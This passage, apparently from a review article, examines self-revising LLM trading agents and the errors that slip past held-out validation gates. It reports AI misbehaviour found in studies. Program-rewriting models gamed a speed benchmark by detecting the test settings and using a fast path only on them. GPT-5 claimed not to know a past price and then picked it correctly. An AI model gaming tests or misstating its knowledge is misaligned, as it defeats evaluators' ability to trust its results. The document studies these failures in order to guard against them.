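Revising the prompt gave a higher return than the fixed prompt in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and stock, including all seven on Eli Lilly. With OpenAI's o3, for example, a loss of 6.1% became a gain of 9.0%. Reflection gave a lower return than the fixed prompt in 11 of the 21 combinations.

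These 21 results come from only three price histories. If the revised prompts all made agents more cautious about Eli Lilly, the fall in that one stock could produce all seven successes. The study also has no control in which a model rewrites the prompt without seeing the scores. Some of the gain might come from better wording, which needs no market feedback.

Papadakis and colleagues describe a "reflection paradox" with Eli Lilly stock, in which reflection tended to hurt a model more the better it did with the fixed prompt. The correlation between a model's return with the fixed prompt and the change in its return under reflection was −0.78. But that change is the return with reflection minus the fixed-prompt return, so a lucky fixed-prompt result makes the change look worse. If the two sets of returns were unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation would be about −0.71.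 The observed −0.78 is therefore weak evidence that reflection disrupts models that trade well in particular.

### AllPath: human approval, then automatic revision

EvolveTrade and ATLAS replayed past markets, whereas the agent in *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) traded on a live paper account from August 2026. Each of its strategies is a file that gives the agent's reasons for holding a share and its rules for buying and selling it. Every night, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to these reasons and rules. The model cannot change which actions need a person's approval or switch a strategy on or off.

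For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each proposal from the nightly review, and approved four of the six. The first corrected a limit on position size that had no effect because a file gave it as 12 where the system expected 0.12. The two rejected proposals would have had the agent buy more shares near the market price after a rise. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall.

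For the next five weeks, revisions from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed checks by ordinary code. All 56 passed, which is unsurprising because the code checked only that the file had not changed since the model read it, that the version number had increased and that the protected fields were intact. No check tested whether a rule would make money, and some serious faults in the wider system also passed every gate.

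The operator still reviewed the agent's rules, but after they had taken effect instead of before. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added automatically, after a median of eight days. Under the earlier arrangement, a decision took a median of 8.8 hours. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule for selling options, which the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. A removal does not prove that a rule was bad, since the operator may have reorganised the strategy for other reasons.

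Zhang does not report a return and says that seven and a half weeks was too short to support a claim about performance. The design also could not have detected a benefit from revision, because the two arrangements covered different weeks, no unrevised copy of the agent traded alongside, and the operator who judged the proposals was the paper's first author. The study does show that a person may reject proposals that pass every code check, since the operator rejected two such proposals.

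### Steward: one refusal and one late revision

In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran Steward, a system of nine language-model agents, on a paper-trading account from 8 April to 10 September 2026. Four agents analyse news, company filings, economic data and prices, and another chooses the positions. Fixed code calculates the orders and enforces risk limits. Revisions cannot change that code or the prompts of the two agents that check risk and review positions.

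At the end of each quarter, a model reads 90 days of graded results and can propose up to three short additions to the other six agents' prompts. It must justify each addition with a number from the results. The gate rejects additions that are too long, are too similar to existing ones, or contain words such as "always" and "never". It doesn't test whether an addition improves trading.

In June, the model found that 14 of 20 purchases graded as mistakes had been made despite a warning in the news. It proposed adding a rule to the prompt that such a warning should limit the size of a purchase. The gate rejected the addition only because it had 282 characters and the limit was 200. Feng and colleagues later replayed 15 mornings with and without the addition, and position sizes changed no more than they did when the same prompt was run twice, so the revision was useless. They raised the limit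 to 300 characters before the next cycle, so the same text would then have passed the length check.

On 30 September the gate accepted an addition to the daily review agent's prompt, an instruction to act on opportunities that the agent had listed as missed on three or more evenings. In two replays of each of ten evenings with such opportunities, the agent used the requested format in 5 of 20 runs, compared with none before. But it named no more of the repeatedly missed shares than before (25 of 64, compared with 26), because its input did not include the count it needed.

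Over the 102 trading days to 10 September, Steward gained 5.0%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.4%. Steward's Sharpe ratio was 1.39, with a standard error of about 1.6. Steward had sold its chip shares in May, so it lost only 0.3% between 22 June and 29 July, when a fund of chip shares fell 24.6%.

This record can't show a benefit from the quarterly revisions, because the only accepted one came 20 days after the record ended. Code made a smaller change to the system each evening by adding the latest grades and forecasting results to the agents' shared memory. Steward tended to hold more shares after its forecasts had been more accurate, but the relation was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and no copy ran without the grades for comparison.

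Much of the shortfall also had causes other than the prompts. In a simulation, the positions that the agents wanted would have returned 12.2%, but 180 of the 492 orders expired or were cancelled, and the fixed rules reduced others. Feng and colleagues would have needed to run a frozen copy of Steward over the same period to measure the value of revision. If the two copies' returns had a correlation of 0.95, a 102-day test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain in Sharpe ratio only if the gain were about 1.2 or more.

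## Which errors pass through a held-out gate?

A held-out gate can catch a revision that fits accidents of the feedback data, because the same accidents are unlikely to recur in the gate data. It cannot catch an error that affects both sets in the same way. If Δ is a revision's true gain, its measured gain on any set of data is

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+b+u$$

where u is sampling noise and b is an error that the test makes every time, such as a trading cost missing from the simulator. More gate data shrinks u but leaves b unchanged. Comparing the gate score with the score on a final holdout doesn't reveal b either, because both scores contain it and the subtraction cancels it out.

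If the invented trading agent's real costs exceed the simulated ones by 0.01% of its portfolio per day, its average excess return is 0.03% a day instead of 0.04%, and its true Sharpe ratio is 0.53 instead of 0.71. Testing it on twenty more years of unseen data, simulated with the same costs, would only make the owner more confident in the 0.71.

### Information from the future

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay planted a strategy that had access to each share's next-day return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on data from 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 on the held-out data from 2022 to 2025, so its inflation was negative. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00, and it also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting. Both tests check whether a search selected a strategy that did well by luck, but this one did well because it used future returns.

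A small timing error can produce results that look like ordinary skill, whereas a Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any owner suspicious. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for one day after good earnings news and shorted it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the program matched headlines to prices by calendar date and assumed a trade at that day's close. It lost 0.07% per trade when the program used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening. Many of the headlines came out after the close, so the first version traded at prices set before the news was published.

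A gate on a different year would have accepted this mistake. Wang compared the two methods for good and bad earnings news and for good and bad company forecasts, in each of three years. Matching by date gave the higher return in all 12 cases.

Agents that search the web can find information from after the cutoff even with a date filter. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested filters from several search providers, and all of them let through pages that revealed outcomes. One provider gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let them all through. With those results, Google's Gemini achieved a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the market's forecasts scored on live evidence. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) lists several causes of such leaks, including pages edited after their stated date, links to newer articles and wrong dates, and the absence of a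 report can also hint at the outcome.

Official statistics can also leak future information, because agencies correct them later. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examined a Google forecasting method that had used corrected data. The method was compared with a combined forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had only the figures available at the time. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts, those with the largest later corrections, accounted for 20% of Google's reported advantage.

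The choice of shares can also contain hindsight. Wang's benchmark covers 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. If the invented agent's owner chose its fifteen companies for their present size, every past year in the backtest benefits from that choice.

The best protection against leaks is a system that cannot use future data. None of the approved indicators in Gençay's system contains future data, and the program trades on each signal a day later. An owner can also test for leaks directly. Wang's program replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the model's recorded replies. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, future data has leaked into it.

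This check also needs testing. Wang planted four kinds of leak, and the original check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run. It tested days when the agent made no decision, so it missed leaks that lasted a single evening. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks.

### Outcomes the model remembers

Replacing future prices with random ones cannot detect what a language model learned in training. A model trained on text from early 2026 may already have read about the feedback, gate and holdout years. The trading model might recall how a share performed, and the revising model might write a rule that suits the gate year without being shown the gate data.

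Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But in a separate test, showing the model the companies' names did not improve its forecasts, so a model that has memorized a period may still not use that information when trading.

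A revision loop could find wording that draws out a model's memorised knowledge of the past. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deliberately optimises a prompt to do this. If a loop greedily accepts revisions based on their score in a year the model has memorised, it would reward any revision that had the same effect by accident.

Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not solve the problem. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about American economic data, share prices and interest rates. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, compared with about 27% for guessing. When the researchers told it to answer as if on an earlier date, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only to 75%. For example, it said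 it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct price from four options. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a study of nine models and 470 forecasting questions.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) treats leaks through retrieval and leaks through memory as separate problems. To prevent leaks through retrieval, it replaces the live web with a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each forecasting question has its own cutoff time, and the database returns only posts written before it. The agent cannot loosen this restriction. The archive does not prevent leaks through memory, so Ye and colleagues chose questions from a period later than all nine models they tested. They can rerun the test on newer questions as new models come out.

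Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models, but the choice of questions may exaggerate this benefit. Ye and colleagues used an automated check to score how strongly the archive supported each question's actual outcome, and kept only questions with strong evidence. The selection therefore relied on hindsight, even though no agent could read a later post.

If either the trading model or the revising model may have learned the outcomes, only later data can provide a clean test of profit. A model's stated training cutoff is an imperfect guide to how late the data must be. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of the facts they tested faded after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. They recommend measuring when a model's knowledge ends. But Xu and colleagues point out that a model that fails a set of questions about a period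 may still know other things about it. It is safer to use data from after both models were released, and to record their exact versions, because a provider may update a hosted model under the same name.

Models trained only on text from before a fixed date could make older years usable. But the ones Qian and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, did little better than chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

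A model's performance may fall after the cutoff because it was relying on memory or because the market changed, and a comparison with a simple rule can help distinguish the two. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), leading models' scores fell as the test period approached the present, while the score of a rule that followed recent price trends stayed stable. This makes a harder market a less likely explanation, but does not rule it out.

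### Market drift mistaken for skill

Share prices have tended to rise over long periods, so a strategy that merely holds shares can pass tests on the feedback data, the gate data and the final holdout. *Hard to Fool* describes an options strategy that made money if the S&P 500 rose overnight. The strategy passed every validation gate with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit in that period came from the index's movement. The lower confidence bound on the remaining profit was below zero.

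The system now removes the market's contribution before it judges strategies of this kind. It fits a line

$$r_t=\alpha+\beta m_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where r_t is the profit on trade t and m_t is the market's movement while the trade was open. The gate then tests the part of the profit that m_t doesn't explain, which averages α. The adjustment is imperfect for options, because their profits do not follow the market in a straight line.

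Testing a rule's opposite can also show that its profit comes from drift. In a search over 232 simple rules for funds, four passed the first stage. All four depended on the fund's price change over the previous 20 days, but some bought after a fall and others after a rise. If both directions make money, the condition is probably irrelevant and the profit comes from holding the funds while they rise. The rules that went on to validation failed there, but they might have passed if prices had also risen steadily during the gate period.

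The same applies to changes in an agent's instructions. Wang added four risk rules to a prompt, including limits on position size and a minimum amount of cash in weak markets. Returns rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points over nine pairs of runs, although the confidence interval included zero. The daily differences added up to 9.0 points. Only 1.0 point came from holding different shares, and nearly all the rest came from how much money was in shares and when.

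A useful control for the invented agent's Monday rule would be to hold the same amount of extra cash on another weekday. If the Sharpe ratio improves just as much, the rule's benefit does not come from choosing Monday.

### Fills and costs that exist only in the simulator

A backtest normally uses the same assumptions about trading in every period. If it assumes orders always fill immediately at the displayed price, a strategy that depends on this will do well in every split. That may partly explain why the order-placement strategy evolved by Kvasiuk and colleagues transferred so well to 2025. Selection adds to the problem because revisions that trade more often benefit more when simulated trading costs are too low.

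Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of assumptions about how orders are filled by replaying stored decisions from five models in two simulators. One filled every order in full immediately. The other added a delay, limited order size and charged more for large orders. The second simulator lowered the average return by 10.4% and the Sharpe ratio by 21.3%. These figures come from artificial prices that all rose over 24 days, so the effect in a real market could be quite different.

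Replaying stored decisions was necessary because the models often made different decisions when run again. When Xue ran them separately in the two simulators, the decisions matched throughout in only 19.8% of the paired runs. But a replay does not show how an agent would respond to a late or missing fill, so the owner also needs to rerun the agent under the more realistic conditions.

More price history cannot correct a wrong assumption about trading costs. *Hard to Fool* used up one final holdout on an options strategy after recording real trading costs for only one night. It now requires measured costs before anyone opens the holdout, and it reports the breakeven cost, the cost at which a strategy's profit disappears. The owner can compare this with the cost of small real orders, although larger orders may cost more.

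### Shortcuts that suit only the test

A search can also exploit features that all the test cases share. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied searches in which language models rewrote programs to run faster. After each rewrite, the search measured the program's speed on a few fixed settings, such as particular problem sizes, and kept the faster version. After each search, Gallego ran the winning program on a setting the search had not used.

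Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the original program on the tested settings, 16 gave almost no improvement, ran slower or produced wrong answers on the unseen setting. Two of those 16 were harmless cases in which the hardware left no room for improvement. One program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the tested settings but 10% slower on the unseen one. It checked which setting it was running on and used its fast method only for those in the test. Selecting for speed on known settings was enough to produce this behavior, without anyone asking the models to cheat.

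More measurements on the same settings would not have exposed these shortcuts. Most of the programs would also have passed a correctness check, because they still gave the right answers on the unseen setting, but slowly.

The unseen setting must also stay secret. In three tasks the instructions accidentally revealed it, and some winning programs passed by including a special case for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, those special cases disappeared. On one task, the new winner ran at 0.68 times the original speed on the unseen setting, while the earlier winner had run at 2.31 times. Each search ran only once per condition, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the code of the earlier programs shows how they passed. Keeping the setting out of the instructions is not enough if a model can guess it, for example because it is a common standard.

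A trading policy could use company names as a similar shortcut. If the feedback and gate data cover the same fifteen companies, a rule to buy more Nvidia may pass the gate simply because Nvidia rose in both periods. Testing the policy on other companies would help show whether its rules generalize.

### Relations that end and strategies nobody is watching

A gate cannot test a relation on events that haven't happened yet. *What survives honest evaluation?* includes a set of weekly trading rules for gold that a human trader had used. The rules made 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while holding gold over the later period returned 257%. The market may have changed, but the rules may also never have worked, because their Sharpe ratio in the first period was only 0.33, about one standard error above zero.

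Monitoring a policy after deployment reveals errors slowly, because it takes years of returns to distinguish skill from luck. The policy's owner therefore needs to set a loss limit in advance instead of waiting for proof that the market relation it relies on has ended. The limit will sometimes stop a good policy during an unlucky period.

Other failures come from the system around the policy. Zhang reports several from AllPath, the agent that revised its strategies on a live paper account. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days, so the system did not monitor them and their instructions to sell after a large fall were inactive. Every page showed them as working normally.

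In another incident, the broker reported that an order had succeeded but gave no order number. AllPath recorded the order as submitted, although no order existed. This happened with five rules that could each trigger only once, so the system treated them as already used.

The operator found both problems by hand. AllPath now marks unmonitored strategies on every page and treats a reply without an order number as an error. A backtest has no live monitoring or broker replies, so it could not have revealed either problem.

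### What each error requires besides a larger holdout

The remedies can conflict. Data from after the models' release exclude outcomes that were in the training data, but they may cover only a few months of one kind of market. Adding older data brings in more kinds of market, along with outcomes that the training data may have included. Live paper trading provides new outcomes only in real time, and the owner must still check that simulated fills match real ones.

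| Error | What the owner needs | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked information | Publication times for all inputs, and tests with planted leaks | Hindsight in the choice of shares or questions |
| Remembered outcomes | Events later than the release of every model used | An unannounced update to a hosted model |
| Market drift | Profit adjusted for market movement, and a test of the opposite rule | Exposure that the adjustment leaves out |
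| Simulator error | Measured fills and costs, and a breakeven cost | Larger orders that move the price |
| Test-specific shortcuts | Secret settings or companies of a different kind | Settings the model can guess |
| Regime change | Tests in several kinds of market, and loss limits set in advance | A new kind of market |
| Operating faults | Regular comparison of the agent's records with the broker's | Faults that leave both records in agreement |
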